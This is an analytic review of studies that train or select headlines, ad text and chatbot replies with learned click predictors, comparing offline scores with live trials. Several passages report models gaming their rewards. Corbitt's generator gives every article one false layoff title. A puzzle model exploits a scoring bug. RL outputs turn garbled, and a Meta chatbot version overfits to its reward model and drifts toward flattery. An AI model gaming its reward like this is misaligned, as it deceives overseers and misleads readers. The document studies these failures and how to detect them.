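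Xu and colleagues used this score as the reward in reinforcement learning. For one article, the generator wrote a headline that translates as "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction", and the scorer gave it 0.99996 out of 1. This looks like extremal Goodhart. The training data probably contained little text like this, so the scorer had no basis for rating it.

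The remedy was to mix RL with ordinary training, in which the generator learns to imitate headlines that people have written. Xu and colleagues set the mix separately for each article:

$$L = (1-s)\,L_{\text{RL}} + s\,L_{\text{imitation}}$$

Here *L* is the training loss, and *s* is the scorer's rating of the human-written headline. If that headline is already sensational, the generator mostly learns to imitate it. If it is plain, imitation would work against the goal, so the RL reward gets more weight. Most human headlines scored close to zero, so RL would have had 76% of the weight on average, and the generator still wrote a few unnatural phrases. Dropping articles whose human headline scored below 0.1 solved this.

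Ten annotators then judged the headlines for 50 articles:

| Source of the headlines | Judged sensational | Judged fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 42.6% | 80.0% |
| Imitation, then extra training on headlines scoring above 0.5 | 47.8% | 71.4% |
| RL and imitation in equal parts | 51.8% | 79.4% |
| RL and imitation, mix set per article | 60.8% | 79.4% |
| People | 57.8% | 80.6% |

A fixed half-and-half mix of RL and imitation produced headlines as fluent as those from the adjustable mix, so the adjustment mainly made them more sensational. The three-point lead over human headlines is small enough to be due to chance. Xu and colleagues give the garbled headline as an example but don't report how often RL produced such text without enough imitation.

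They stopped RL training when the scorer's ratings stopped rising on held-out articles, a rule that can't detect overoptimisation.

The annotators judged sensationalism and fluency, but not accuracy or whether they would click. One plain headline, "View: the trap of economic recovery in India", became "Will India become the next China?", which drops the warning. The generator learned several techniques, including asking questions, although Jung and An found that question headlines tended to lose to other headlines on Upworthy.

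### Popularity and faithfulness

Song, Shuai and colleagues (2020), in *Attractive or Faithful?*, tried to make headlines more popular while keeping them accurate. Their system picks a sentence from the article and rewrites it as a headline. A popularity predictor provides a reward for both steps, and the rest of the training pulls the output towards the human-written headline.

Only platforms have click data, so Song and colleagues trained the predictor on comment counts from the Daily Mail, a British newspaper. They checked this substitute against earlier research on which headline features go with a higher click-through rate. Comment counts matched that research on seven of eight features, and share counts matched it on six. This is weak support, because the check compares general tendencies and gives little evidence on whether comments identify the better of two headlines for one article.

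They report that their headlines were more attractive than those of earlier systems, by 71.03% according to human judges and by at least 27.60% according to the predictor, with comparable faithfulness. The predictor's score is weak evidence of attractiveness, because the system was trained to raise it.

### One title for every article

Kyle Corbitt, who worked on RL tools at OpenPipe, described a much more complete failure in his 2025 talk *How to Train Your Agent*. He had trained a reward model on Hacker News posts and their votes, the same kind of data that Woolf's optimiser used. He then used RL to train a generator to write titles that the reward model scored highly.

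Corbitt, a heavy user of the site, read the titles and judged that they improved for about the first 1,000 training steps. Near step 1,200 the score jumped. The generator had started to give every article the same title, "Google lays off 80% of workforce", regardless of its content.

Corbitt said this title probably would get votes, so the reward model wasn't obviously wrong about what Hacker News readers like. But past titles about layoffs mostly belonged to articles about layoffs, and people voted partly because of the news. When the generator copied such a title, that didn't make the news true. This is causal Goodhart, and more data of the same kind would not have fixed it, because accurate titles don't show how readers treat false ones.

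A simple model shows how such a collapse can look sudden. Suppose a title starts with a probability of one in a billion and each training step multiplies its odds by 1.02. After 800 steps, the title still makes up less than 1% of the output. It reaches half at about step 1,050 and 99% at about step 1,280. Real training is less regular, because the generator has to write something like the title before the reward can reinforce it. But spot checks could easily miss the title for most of the run.

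Corbitt fixed the problem by adding a second judge to the reward, a language model that read the title and the article and checked whether the title contained anything the article didn't support. Corbitt said in the talk that this "worked great" but gave no figures. The layoff title was easy for this judge to catch because nothing in most of the articles supported it, but a title that exaggerates a real finding would be harder to catch.

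The rising score did not reveal the failure. In another OpenPipe project, which trained a model on a word-grouping puzzle, the score jumped similarly near step 40, and the engineer at first took this for success. The model had learned to put every word in every group, which earned a perfect score because the scoring code didn't check group sizes. Corbitt advises reading the outputs instead of trusting the reward.

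RL is a far stronger search than picking from six because it has no fixed limit on how many times more often it can make a headline appear. Best-of-*n* can select a headline only if it is among the *n* candidates, so it selects that headline at most *n* times as often as the generator writes it. If the generator would give an unrelated article the layoff title once in a billion attempts, the best of six would have that title at most six times in a billion, however high its score.

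*Beyond Quality* rewarded variety in its advertising headlines by measuring how much the wording within a set overlapped and by using the language model DeepSeek-V3 to count the different styles. These rewards would not have stopped Corbitt's generator from reusing one varied set for every article. The click predictor and the quality model both receive the content as well as the headline, which could help, but only if they had learned to give lower scores to headlines that misdescribe the content.

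### Asking why a headline won

Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025), in *Why it Works*, tried to prevent this kind of failure by having the generator learn from explanations as well as results. The Yale project used the Upworthy archive and added the articles' text.

The standard approach in the comparison was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the generator on pairs of winning and losing headlines without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but a headline's score comes from the generator itself:

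$$r = \beta \log \frac{\text{probability under the trained generator}}{\text{probability under the original generator}}$$

Training makes winning headlines more likely and losing ones less likely until the scores fit the results. The constant β controls how much the generator has to change to fit a given preference.

According to slides by Sudhir (2026), plain DPO in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common. The generator also overused its top five words and almost stopped using words outside the 500 most common.

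An increase of this size doesn't require a large error in the data. Suppose that headlines with a certain phrase beat otherwise similar ones 56% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is a score difference of ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. Sudhir's slides don't give the value of β, but at 0.1, a common setting, the phrase's odds rise by a factor of e^(0.24/0.1), or about 11. For a phrase that wins 58% of the time, the factor is about 25. A real but small advantage can therefore lead to heavy overuse. The A/B tests couldn't measure how readers would respond if a site put the same phrase in a large share of its headlines.

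When the predictor picks one of six candidate headlines, a phrase can become at most six times as common. If the generator uses the phrase in 1% of headlines, at most 5.9% of the picks will contain it.

As an alternative, Wang and colleagues use a language model to propose general hypotheses about why one headline beat another. They validate these hypotheses over repeated rounds and use the ones that prove useful to guide the DPO training. They compare these hypotheses to constraints from a theory, which tie the training to principles that should hold in new contexts rather than to passing patterns in the data.

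The validation matters because a language model can produce a plausible reason for any result, including one due to chance. Sudhir's slides compare two headlines about the death penalty, one with 19 clicks from 3,017 impressions and the other with 26 from 2,974. They attribute the 38% difference in click-through rate to framing, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large between two equally attractive headlines more than a quarter of the time. This one result might be noise, so the hypothesis needs support from many other tests.

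According to Sudhir's slides, the guided model's headlines won the human evaluation "handily". Sudhir also reports that guided training kept the vocabulary diverse and achieved much higher engagement with a quarter of the A/B tests.

That evaluation relied on people's judgments of the headlines, while the A/B tests recorded clicks, and the two can differ. Judgments may be the better measure of whether a headline is good, but they can't show whether the guided headlines would get more clicks than the clickbait. The comparison also doesn't isolate the predictor's errors, because the guidance changed both what the generator learned and how far it moved from its original style.

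### Steering the wording away from clickbait

A generator can also follow a score while it writes, with no change to its weights. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, did this with two guide models. One estimates how much a partly written headline resembles clickbait, and the other detects techniques such as emotional framing or withholding information. Before the generator chooses each next word (strictly, a token, which may be part of a word), the guides adjust its probability:

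$$\log p = \log p_{\text{generator}} + \lambda_{\text{pos}}S_{\text{technique}} - \lambda_{\text{neg}}S_{\text{clickbait}} + \text{constant}$$

λ_pos sets the strength of the technique guide, and λ_neg sets the strength of the clickbait guide. In the examples with clickbait control, λ_pos was 0.5 and λ_neg was 1. Suppose a word would raise both scores by 0.8. The technique guide multiplies its relative probability by e^0.4, or 1.5, and the clickbait guide multiplies it by e^(−0.8), or 0.45. Together they cut it by about a third. The clickbait score lies between 0 and 1, so at this setting the clickbait guide can cut a word's relative probability by at most 63%, which discourages clickbait at every word but doesn't rule it out.

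Both guides learned from artificial examples. Aperstein and colleagues took neutral headlines from the news agency Reuters and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write an exaggerated version of each, using up to three clickbait techniques. On held-out examples, the clickbait guide had an AUC above 0.99. Aperstein and colleagues acknowledge that such a high figure is expected when one model has written all the clickbait to the same instructions. The guide may miss exaggerations from other sources.

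In the training data, every headline that used one of the techniques was clickbait, and every other headline was neutral. No example showed the restrained use of a technique that the system is supposed to produce. The two guides therefore learned from nearly the same contrast, and one pushes the generator towards the style that the other pushes it away from.

The paper's only evidence for the rewrites is five examples. Aperstein and colleagues describe the versions with clickbait control as more restrained, but some don't seem so. Without clickbait control, a neutral headline about Lockheed Martin winning a $450 million Pentagon contract became a question about what was behind the $450 million investment. With control, it became "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?", which drops the amount and hints at a scandal. Another controlled rewrite adds "Behind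 Closed Doors" and "Encryption Secrets" to a story about a policy dispute over Apple. The paper leaves human judgments and real engagement data to future work.

### Learning a strategy from past headlines

A site that has never run A/B tests still has a log of the headlines it published and how each one did. In *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) developed a method for learning from such a log. They are mainly concerned that the log contains very few of the headlines that could have been written for each article. A predictor has to extrapolate to the rest, and optimisation will favour headlines whose performance it overestimates.

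Their method, PolicyLift, reduces the number of things the predictor has to judge. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder sorts the logged headlines into a small number of groups, each representing a strategy. Its training favours groups that help to predict the outcome and that appear with all kinds of articles.
2. For a new article, a model predicts the average outcome for each group and picks the best one, excluding groups that the old generator rarely used for such articles.
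3. The old generator writes headlines until one falls into the chosen group, and the site publishes that one.

The last step takes the first headline from the chosen group, whereas best-of-*n* takes the highest scorer. If the group makes up a tenth of the generator's output, this takes ten draws on average and moves the output by log 10, or 2.3 nats, about as far as picking the best of 26. But the published headline is a typical member of its group, so the search doesn't select for the individual headlines with the largest prediction errors.

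Schweisthal and colleagues prove that if the chosen groups have a higher average outcome than the old generator's mix, the published headlines will have the same advantage. The result is exact only if the generator can keep drawing headlines until one matches the chosen group. The log must also record everything that influenced both the choice of headline and the outcome. If editors gave emotional headlines to stories they already expected to do well, the method could wrongly attribute the stories' success to the headlines. Even if both conditions hold, the predictor can choose the wrong group.

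For the headline experiment, Schweisthal and colleagues combined excerpts from Upworthy articles with headlines by GPT-5.4 mini. A simulator assigned the rewards, using rules about which strategy suits which topic and tone. The table gives the average gain in reward over the original generator for different ways of forming the groups:

| How the groups were formed | Gain in simulated reward |
|---|---|
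| To predict the outcome and appear with all kinds of articles | 0.048 |
| At random | 0.040 |
| By general similarity | 0.022 |
| Only to predict the outcome | 0.006 |

The last row supports the warning about scarce data. Groups that only had to be predictive achieved about an eighth of the full method's gain. However, the random groups did almost as well as the full method, and the difference is within the margin of error, so it is unclear how much the learned strategies contributed. In a separate test on personalised movie texts, the predictive-only groups had a slightly higher average gain than the full method, but their results varied more.

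The simulated reward follows known rules, and Schweisthal and colleagues gave the learning methods some features designed to make those rules recoverable. The rules behind real clicks aren't known, so such features can't be built for them. The researchers suggest live A/B tests as future work.

### Small searches and live readers

All these studies optimised harder against the score than best-of-six does. None reports the test that would matter most to a publisher, which is whether real readers click more often on the top scorer of a small batch than on a headline chosen without the score. Xu and colleagues and Song and colleagues relied on annotators, Corbitt read the titles himself, and Sudhir's presentation reports a human evaluation but no live test. Aperstein and colleagues used no readers, and Schweisthal and colleagues simulated them.

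Trials on platforms come closer. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested a predictor's choices on live users, but the choices were push notifications rather than headlines. *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested headlines, but it used a generator already trained with reinforcement learning, and relied partly on live feedback to make the final choice.

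The missing comparison could be small. Suppose a publisher generates seven headlines for each article and has the predictor score six of them. Half the readers see the highest-scoring headline and half see the unscored seventh. Each of these two headlines gets about 3,600 impressions, the Upworthy average. If true click-through rates average 1.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the normal-error model gives a gain of 0.13 percentage points for a predictor as accurate as Nextdoor's. About 65 articles would then give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With a predictor that is right 57% of the time, the expected gain is less than half as large, and the publisher would need about 340 articles.

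## Live trials on platforms

Experiments on real readers need a lot of traffic, so large platforms have run most live trials of trained predictors. Few of these trials involve news headlines. The closest match to picking one headline out of six is Nextdoor's trial of subject lines for its notification emails.

### Nextdoor's subject lines

Each of these emails features one neighbour's post, and Nextdoor had been using the post's first few words as the subject line. Zeng and colleagues tried three replacements and measured the change in sessions, meaning visits to Nextdoor:

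| Subject line | Change in sessions |
|---|---|
| Written by ChatGPT | −6.5% |
| Extracted from the post by ChatGPT | −2.8% |
| Predictor's choice between the extracted line and the rule-based one | +1% |

Without the predictor, ChatGPT reduced visits even when it only copied text from the post. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports similar losses from Nextdoor's push notifications, which had no predictor. In three trials, each measured after a week, users opened the AI-written notifications 6% to 14% less often than the rule-based ones. Notifications that turned the post into a question did worst. One suggested reason is that a good summary tells users everything, so they don't need to open the notification.

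The subject-line predictor was right 66.85% of the time. The rule-based line had won about 60% of the comparisons in Nextdoor's data, so always choosing it would have been right nearly as often. The predictor's precision was 0.67 and its recall was 0.37. If these refer to wins for ChatGPT, which fits the overall accuracy, the predictor was right two-thirds of the time when it chose ChatGPT's line, but it found only 37% of the cases where that line was better.

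Those figures imply that the predictor chose ChatGPT's line for about 22% of posts. If the share was the same in the live trial, the 1% rise in sessions came from changing about one email in five, which means a 4.5% rise for those emails. Using ChatGPT's extracted line everywhere had produced a 2.8% drop, so the drop on the remaining posts must have been about 5%. This is rough arithmetic across separate results, but it shows that a weak predictor can be useful if it identifies some of the posts where ChatGPT helps and leaves the rest unchanged.

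Zeng and colleagues also tried a longer search. Offline, the best of five ChatGPT lines had an average score 1.42 times that of a single line. In the live trial, best-of-*n* did no better than the two-way choice.

They blamed noise, because the groups in this trial did not share a cache, which stores the line written for a post so that other users get the same one. The groups could therefore get different ChatGPT lines for the same post by chance, which would make a small gain hard to detect.

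The winner's curse could also explain the result, because most of a top score's lead is luck when the predictor is this weak. Nextdoor's training data may also have contributed. It compared ChatGPT's lines with rule-based ones, so the predictor may have learned which kind of line suits a post without learning to rank five ChatGPT lines. The published data are not enough to separate these explanations, but repeating the trial with a shared cache would at least test the first one.

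Nextdoor used several safeguards. The extraction prompt made invented facts less likely and left less room for exploits by limiting what the generator could write. The rule-based line remained available as a fallback. Nextdoor checked the predictor's accuracy daily and retrained it periodically.

### Choosing notifications at Kuaishou

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, runs a newer system of the same kind. Its generator writes notifications for a video in several styles, such as suspense or practical advice, and a predictor with an accuracy of 73.6% chooses among them. Bie and colleagues report that the click-through rate rose by 14.1% where the system replaced existing notifications, and by 4.0% across all notifications for the same pool of videos, including those written by people.

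The new system also had a new generator, which Kuaishou had fine-tuned on notifications that had done well, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the predictor. A separate live trial compared two predictors. The larger one was slightly more accurate offline (73.8% against 73.6%), but the smaller one gained more clicks, which shows that offline accuracy can't settle a close choice between predictors.

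Bie and colleagues also explored RL but decided not to rely on it yet. Users click more when a notification mentions a celebrity or a specific number. RL can amplify that preference until the generator adds such details whether or not they appear in the video.

### The favourite that finished 43rd

*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta trial that tested a predictor's top-scoring version against many others. Meta sent 50 versions of a promotional email to 5.1 million people and compared the open rates. People had written ten of them, and a language model had refined the other 40 with help from a predictor trained on the advertiser's past experiments.

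A small search produced each AI version. The language model wrote five alternatives to a human-written text, and the predictor ranked them. The model then received the ranking, criticised the texts and wrote five more. The predictor ranked all ten, and the top one went to a human reviewer.

The best AI version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one, and the top six were all AI versions. But only 22 of the 50 versions beat the average human one, and at least two of those were human, so at most half of the AI versions did. The AI versions also outnumbered the human ones 40 to 10, so they would fill the top six about a quarter of the time even if the two groups were equally good. Two smaller trials, also with more AI versions than human ones, found leads of 46.7% and 36.2%.

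The version with the highest predicted score finished 43rd. That could be bad luck, since a version picked at random would finish 43rd or lower 16% of the time. But the rest of the predictor's ranking was not much better. None of the six versions that beat the best human one was in its top ten. Five of the six were in its top 30, compared with an average of 3.6 for a random ranking.

The predictor may still have been useful earlier, when it chose among ten texts. The texts it chose all had high scores for their batch, so differences between their scores were more likely to be errors. Lee and colleagues did not include AI versions chosen without the predictor, so their results don't show whether the early selection helped.

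They did check the refinement step offline, using two predictors trained on separate sets of experiments. One guided the refinement and the other only scored the results. Lee and colleagues report average gains in Bradley-Terry score, which the table converts into the share of comparisons that the refined texts should win against the first batch:

| Rounds of refinement | Win rate according to the guiding predictor | Win rate according to the other predictor |
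|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9% | 58.8% |
| 2 | 58.2% | 55.5% |
| 3 | 56.9% | 54.0% |

In the second round, the win rate rose slightly according to the guiding predictor but fell according to the other predictor. After three rounds, the refined texts still looked better than the first batch, but the extra refinement had erased more than half of the gain.

This happened after very little search. The generator writes five texts per round, so a run has produced only 15 by the end of the second refinement. Unlike in plain best-of-15 sampling, though, the generator saw between rounds which texts the predictor scored highly. Lee and colleagues therefore used only one round of refinement in the field and made the final choice using the live test.

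### AdLlama

Meta has also trained a language model, AdLlama, directly on a click predictor's scores. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which Meta trained for its advertising tool. The tool suggests new wordings for ads that advertisers have written. They can edit the suggestions and run up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system favours those that perform well.

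Meta trained the predictor on about 7 million pairs of human-written ads that differed only in their main text. Each ad had at least 2,000 impressions. The predictor was only about 57% accurate on new pairs. Meta then used reinforcement learning to train the generator to write ads that the predictor scored higher, with penalties for long text and for moving too far from the original generator.

The trial ran for ten weeks from February to April 2024 and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or an older model trained to imitate curated examples of rewritten ads. After adjusting for differences between advertisers, Jiang and colleagues found that AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 13%. Without adjustment, the rates were 3.04%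 and 3.44%, a rise of 13%. AdLlama probably increased clicks, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Better wording may not explain all of the gain in click-through rate. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more ad versions (19.9 on average, compared with 16.8) but about the same number of ads. More versions give Meta's delivery system more to choose from, which could raise the click-through rate even if the average version were no better. Advertisers also rejected suggestions they disliked. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the generator, the advertisers' choices and the delivery system.

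The predictor's score kept rising as training continued, but after a certain number of steps the text became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation. To choose a version of the generator from before the decline, they used a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and a small set of human preference labels, because the training score did not show when the decline began.

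The two checks complement each other. The second reward model can expose the first one's chance errors, but probably not an error present throughout the data. People can notice that an ad has become repetitive or is unrelated to the product, but they are less able to judge a small difference in clicks.

The 6.7% result is for a version that Meta had chosen carefully. Nobody ran a live trial of the later, overoptimised versions, so AdLlama does not measure how much harm they would have done.

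### Version 12 of a chatbot

Another Meta team did release a model that had been optimised too far. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Chat differs from headlines in many ways, but the team published both the reward models' evaluations and real users' responses.

Meta released eight of the versions after the public launch in July 2024 and tested each for seven days. The trials measured engagement breadth (how regularly users engaged during the week) and engagement depth (the average amount of engagement among those who engaged). Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%. With version 12, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

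Before each release, the team used reward models trained on different conversations to compare the new version's replies with the previous version's. With the reward model trained on user traffic, version 12's reply scored higher 70.7% of the time, while successful versions had usually done so 50% to 65% of the time. With the reward model trained on internal traffic, which came from staff and contractors testing the chatbot, version 12's reply scored higher only 43.7% of the time.

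Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had overfitted to the data behind the user-traffic model. They now treat a large gap between the two models, or an unusually high win rate, as a warning. They also set a target of 60% for the win rate and a ceiling of 65%. Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% and would have failed both tests.

Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit and engagement rose again. This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the limit, because the team made other changes at the same time. For example, version 12 had used far more emojis than most versions, and Meta adjusted its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce them. Emojis alone can't explain version 12's failure, since version 11 also used many and did well. With only one clear failure among eight releases, 65% is a rule of thumb for this chatbot.

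The ceiling would make no sense for best-of-*n*, because even the best of two headlines beats a random one 67% of the time by the predictor's own scores, which is already above the limit. Comparing two reward models is easier to adapt, because a second predictor can disagree with the first one's picks at any *n*.

### Predictors that go out of date

Nie and colleagues also show how quickly a reward model can lose accuracy when the text it scores keeps changing. A model trained on data up to 23 September 2024 identified the preferred reply in 72.5% of pairs from its latest batch of fixed conversations, but in only 57.2% of pairs from the next batch, dated 18 October. On conversations in which annotators chatted live, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing.

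Adding the new batch to the training data restored most of the accuracy each time. Accuracy had declined much faster than Jung and An found for Upworthy headlines, where a gap of more than a year lowered it by only a few points. Upworthy's headlines always came from human editors, whereas Meta kept replacing its chatbot, so the new batches probably contained kinds of replies that the old reward model had not been trained on. A publisher who changes the generator or the prompt should expect a decline closer to Meta's.

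The team was particularly cautious with the models it trained to predict user behaviour, such as whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model could learn to reward flattery. They rarely gave one to a clarifying question, so the predictions favoured long answers. The predictions also depended on the type of conversation and the user's earlier mood, which are poor measures of the latest reply.

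Partly because of version 12, Nie and colleagues kept these models out of RL. They used scores from two of them as additional signals for ranking candidate replies, and then trained the chatbot on the top-ranked replies. Some of the biases matter less in ranking, because every candidate follows the same conversation and an error that depends only on that conversation doesn't change the order, although a preference for flattery still does.

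The team also monitored surface features such as length, emojis and stock phrases, both in the training data and in the chatbot's replies. Hiding a feature from the reward model was not enough to control it. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, but the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues think the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

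### Why weak predictors still produced gains

The predictor's 57% accuracy probably understates what it had learned, which partly explains how it could help to raise clicks across thousands of advertisers. As with Upworthy's headlines, chance in the click counts would make even a perfect predictor look wrong at times. If two ads get 2,000 impressions each and the click-through rate is 3.1%, an ad that is truly 5% better than the other gets more clicks only about 61% of the time. Many of Meta's ads had more impressions than the minimum, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

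The chatbot team measured a similar effect with human labels. On test pairs labelled by one annotator each, training appeared to raise a reward model's accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where three annotators agreed, the same training raised it from 66.8% to 71.0%. Those pairs are easier as well as less noisy, but the comparison shows that noisy labels can hide real learning.

Stronger optimisation, such as RL, can also get a larger gain from a weak signal. In the normal-error model, an accuracy of 57% means an *r* of 0.22, and picking the best of six raises appeal by 0.28 standard deviations. If RL raised the average score by three of the score's standard deviations, and the score still tracked appeal as well as before, appeal would rise by 3 × 0.22, or 0.66 standard deviations. The score eventually stops tracking appeal that well, as happened when AdLlama's text became repetitive,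 so the gain depends on stopping training before then.

The results also depend on what each system was compared with. AdLlama was compared with an imitation model that had never learned from clicks, and Nextdoor's predictor with the first few words of a post. An editor's headline could be much harder to beat. Lee and colleagues' email trial is a better guide to that comparison because it included ten human versions, which the typical AI version did not clearly beat.

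Several of these systems had other checks on bad text besides the predictor. Advertisers chose which of AdLlama's suggestions to run, and text that scored well on Lee and colleagues' predictor still had to pass reviewers and a live test before it reached the final email. The gains therefore don't show what would happen if a publisher automatically used every top-scoring headline.

### What company trials leave out

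In a short trial, a change in when people sign up can look like a change in whether they sign up. Nextdoor added a paragraph about local posts, written by GPT-4 and edited by its marketing staff, to the first of four weekly invitation emails. After one week, sign-ups were 18% lower than with the standard email. After four weeks they were only 0.4% lower, as Zeng and colleagues report in the companion paper. The last three emails were the same for both groups, and apparently people who had ignored the first one signed up later. The trial was small, with fewer than 10,000 emails, but a team that stopped after a week would have recorded only the large early loss, and an early gain could disappear in the same way.

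Novelty is a problem for the same reason. Readers may respond to a new style because it stands out, then stop responding once every headline uses it, and a seven-day trial may be too short to show this. The chatbot trials compared each version with its predecessor, so a series of weekly gains is not a measurement of long-term gain. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the new models did not account for all of the growth in engagement.

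Some advertisers' gains on a platform may also come at other advertisers' expense. AdLlama's advertisers were competing with the control group for the same Facebook users' attention. If some of their extra clicks would otherwise have gone to the control group's ads, giving AdLlama to everyone would raise clicks by less than 6.7%. A trial that randomises by advertiser can't measure how many clicks were diverted in this way. A publisher faces the same problem on a smaller scale when two of its headlines compete on one page.

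The outcomes are mostly clicks, opens and visits, because purchases and other later results are rarer and noisier. The companies decide which trials to publish, and outsiders can't rerun them without the platforms' data. Version 12 is valuable partly because a company chose to describe a failure in detail. Other failed releases may have left no public record, so the published success rate is a poor estimate of how often a publisher's own trial would succeed.

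## Whether clicks measure what readers want

Suppose 1,000 people see an accurate headline. Ten click on it, and eight of them are glad they did. A more teasing headline for the same article gets 13 clicks, but only 60% of those readers are glad they clicked. On average, the teaser brings in 7.8 satisfied readers instead of eight, and 5.2 disappointed ones instead of two. A live A/B test on clicks would pick the teaser, and so would a perfect click predictor.

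The normal-error model can include this second gap. Let ρ be the correlation between a headline's power to attract clicks and its value to the publisher, among the headlines that a generator might write for one article. If the predictor's errors have nothing to do with either, picking the best of *n* changes the average value, in standard deviations, by

$$\rho\, r\, m(n)$$

If the correlation ρ between clicks and satisfaction is 0.5, using a perfect click predictor to choose among six candidates raises satisfaction by an average of 0.63 standard deviations, and using one as accurate as Nextdoor's raises it by 0.32. If ρ is −0.2, satisfaction falls by 0.25 with the perfect predictor and 0.13 with Nextdoor's. The perfect predictor roughly doubles the effect on satisfaction, whether that effect is good or bad. Experiments on clickbait rarely measure clicks and satisfaction for the same headlines,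 so the evidence on ρ is indirect.

### Clickbait and clicks

Clickbait exaggerates a story or withholds part of it so that people click to find out more. Gligorić and colleagues credit Upworthy and its contemporaries with discovering the style through online experiments. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) describe an early success in *When curiosity gaps backfire*. Upworthy's founders took a video captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" and renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and it attracted 17 million views. The style later became a liability, which no click test in 2013 could have measured. In November 2016, Facebook announced changes to its recommendation algorithms to curb clickbait.

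Clickbait doesn't always attract more clicks, though. In *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?*, Molina, Sundar and colleagues (2021) showed 149 people eight headlines each, one plain and seven with a single clickbait feature, such as a question, a list or a superlative. Participants could press "read more", "share", both or neither. For the plain headline, 84 people pressed "read more", compared with 77 for the list, 59 for the question and 55 for the headline with a verb like "could" or "must". Plain headlines got significantly more clicks than four of the seven clickbait types and about as many as the other three. Sharing didn't differ significantly.

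However, the headlines belonged to different stories, and only four of them represented the plain style. One of those four, "Associated Press Reveals Secret Deal Allowing Iran To Expand Nuke Program!", wasn't very plain. A second study removed the differences between stories by having a former journalist write eight headlines for the same political story. Clickbait still didn't arouse more curiosity, but only about 31 of the 249 participants saw each headline, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

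Studies disagree partly because they define clickbait differently. In the third Penn State study, four automatic detectors agreed on only 47% of headlines. According to Penn State's *Clickbait headlines might not lure readers as much, may confuse AI*, some clickbait features, including lists, were linked to higher engagement for three of the four detectors. Researchers using different detectors can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same headlines.

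Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suggest another explanation. They list nine earlier experimental results. Three went against curiosity-style headlines, two favoured them, and four were unclear or mixed. Most of these experiments treated a headline as either clickbait or not. If readers lose interest both when a headline says too little and when it says too much, the result depends on how much information the headlines gave to begin with.

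To test this, they scored headlines for concreteness by averaging ratings of their words. "Tomato" has a rating of 5 and "idea" has 1.62, while the name of a person, place or organisation automatically gets 5. The scores had a correlation of 0.61 with people's ratings of whole headlines. The analysis covered 8,977 sets of Upworthy headlines, each for one article with one image:

| Average concreteness of the set | Share of sets | Effect of a more concrete headline |
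|---|---|---|
| Below 2.58 | 8.7% | More clicks |
| 2.58 to 3.06 | 40.4% | No clear effect |
| Above 3.06 | 50.9% | Fewer clicks |

The effects were small even at the extremes. Among the vaguest headlines, the model predicts a click-through rate of 0.91% for a more concrete version and 0.86% for a less concrete one. Among the most concrete headlines, it predicts 1.06% for the more concrete version and 1.17% for the less concrete one.

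A perfect click predictor would therefore have left some information in Upworthy's headlines, but it would have favoured vaguer wording in about six times as many sets as it favoured more concrete wording. Upworthy's readers may have been unusually fond of vague headlines. Its editors also chose the wording, so concrete headlines may have differed from vague ones in other ways.

The Upworthy tests recorded real clicks on competing headlines for the same article, whereas the Penn State participants pressed a button that led to no article. The studies were also run in different years, and the Penn State team suggests that by the time of its studies clickbait had become too common to stand out, or had made readers wary. Question headlines did poorly in both kinds of evidence, and in Persson and colleagues' analysis of Upworthy they lost clicks.

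### Sharing, trust and understanding

A headline can gain clicks but lose shares and readers' respect for the publisher. In *Did Clickbait Crack the Code on Virality?*, De Bruyn, Mukherjee and Dutta found in a controlled experiment that clickbait often made readers suspect manipulation and think less of the publisher. They also examined 19,386 articles from 27 large online publishers and found that, on average, people shared clickbait articles far less on Twitter than others. But highly emotional headlines got more shares in the experiment, so not every headline that tries to stir the reader is shared less.

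The experiment provides stronger evidence about trust than the Twitter data does about sharing. Articles with clickbait headlines may themselves have been less worth sharing, although De Bruyn and colleagues controlled for topic and other differences. The Penn State participants shared both kinds of headline about equally often, but they saw them on a survey page, where no publisher's reputation was at stake.

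Shares and clicks also record different reactions. Molina and colleagues cite a large Twitter analysis in which nobody clicked on nearly 60% of shared links. They also cite research finding that readers click more on sensational stories but comment more on public affairs. A publisher would choose different headlines depending on whether it counted clicks, shares or comments.

Some readers find a headline interesting but don't click because it already tells them what they wanted to know. Kormelink and Meijer found this through interviews and observation, and Molina and colleagues cite it as one reason why clicks and interest diverge. In an A/B test, these readers count against the headline even though it served them well. Optimising for clicks can therefore make headlines less informative without making any of them false.

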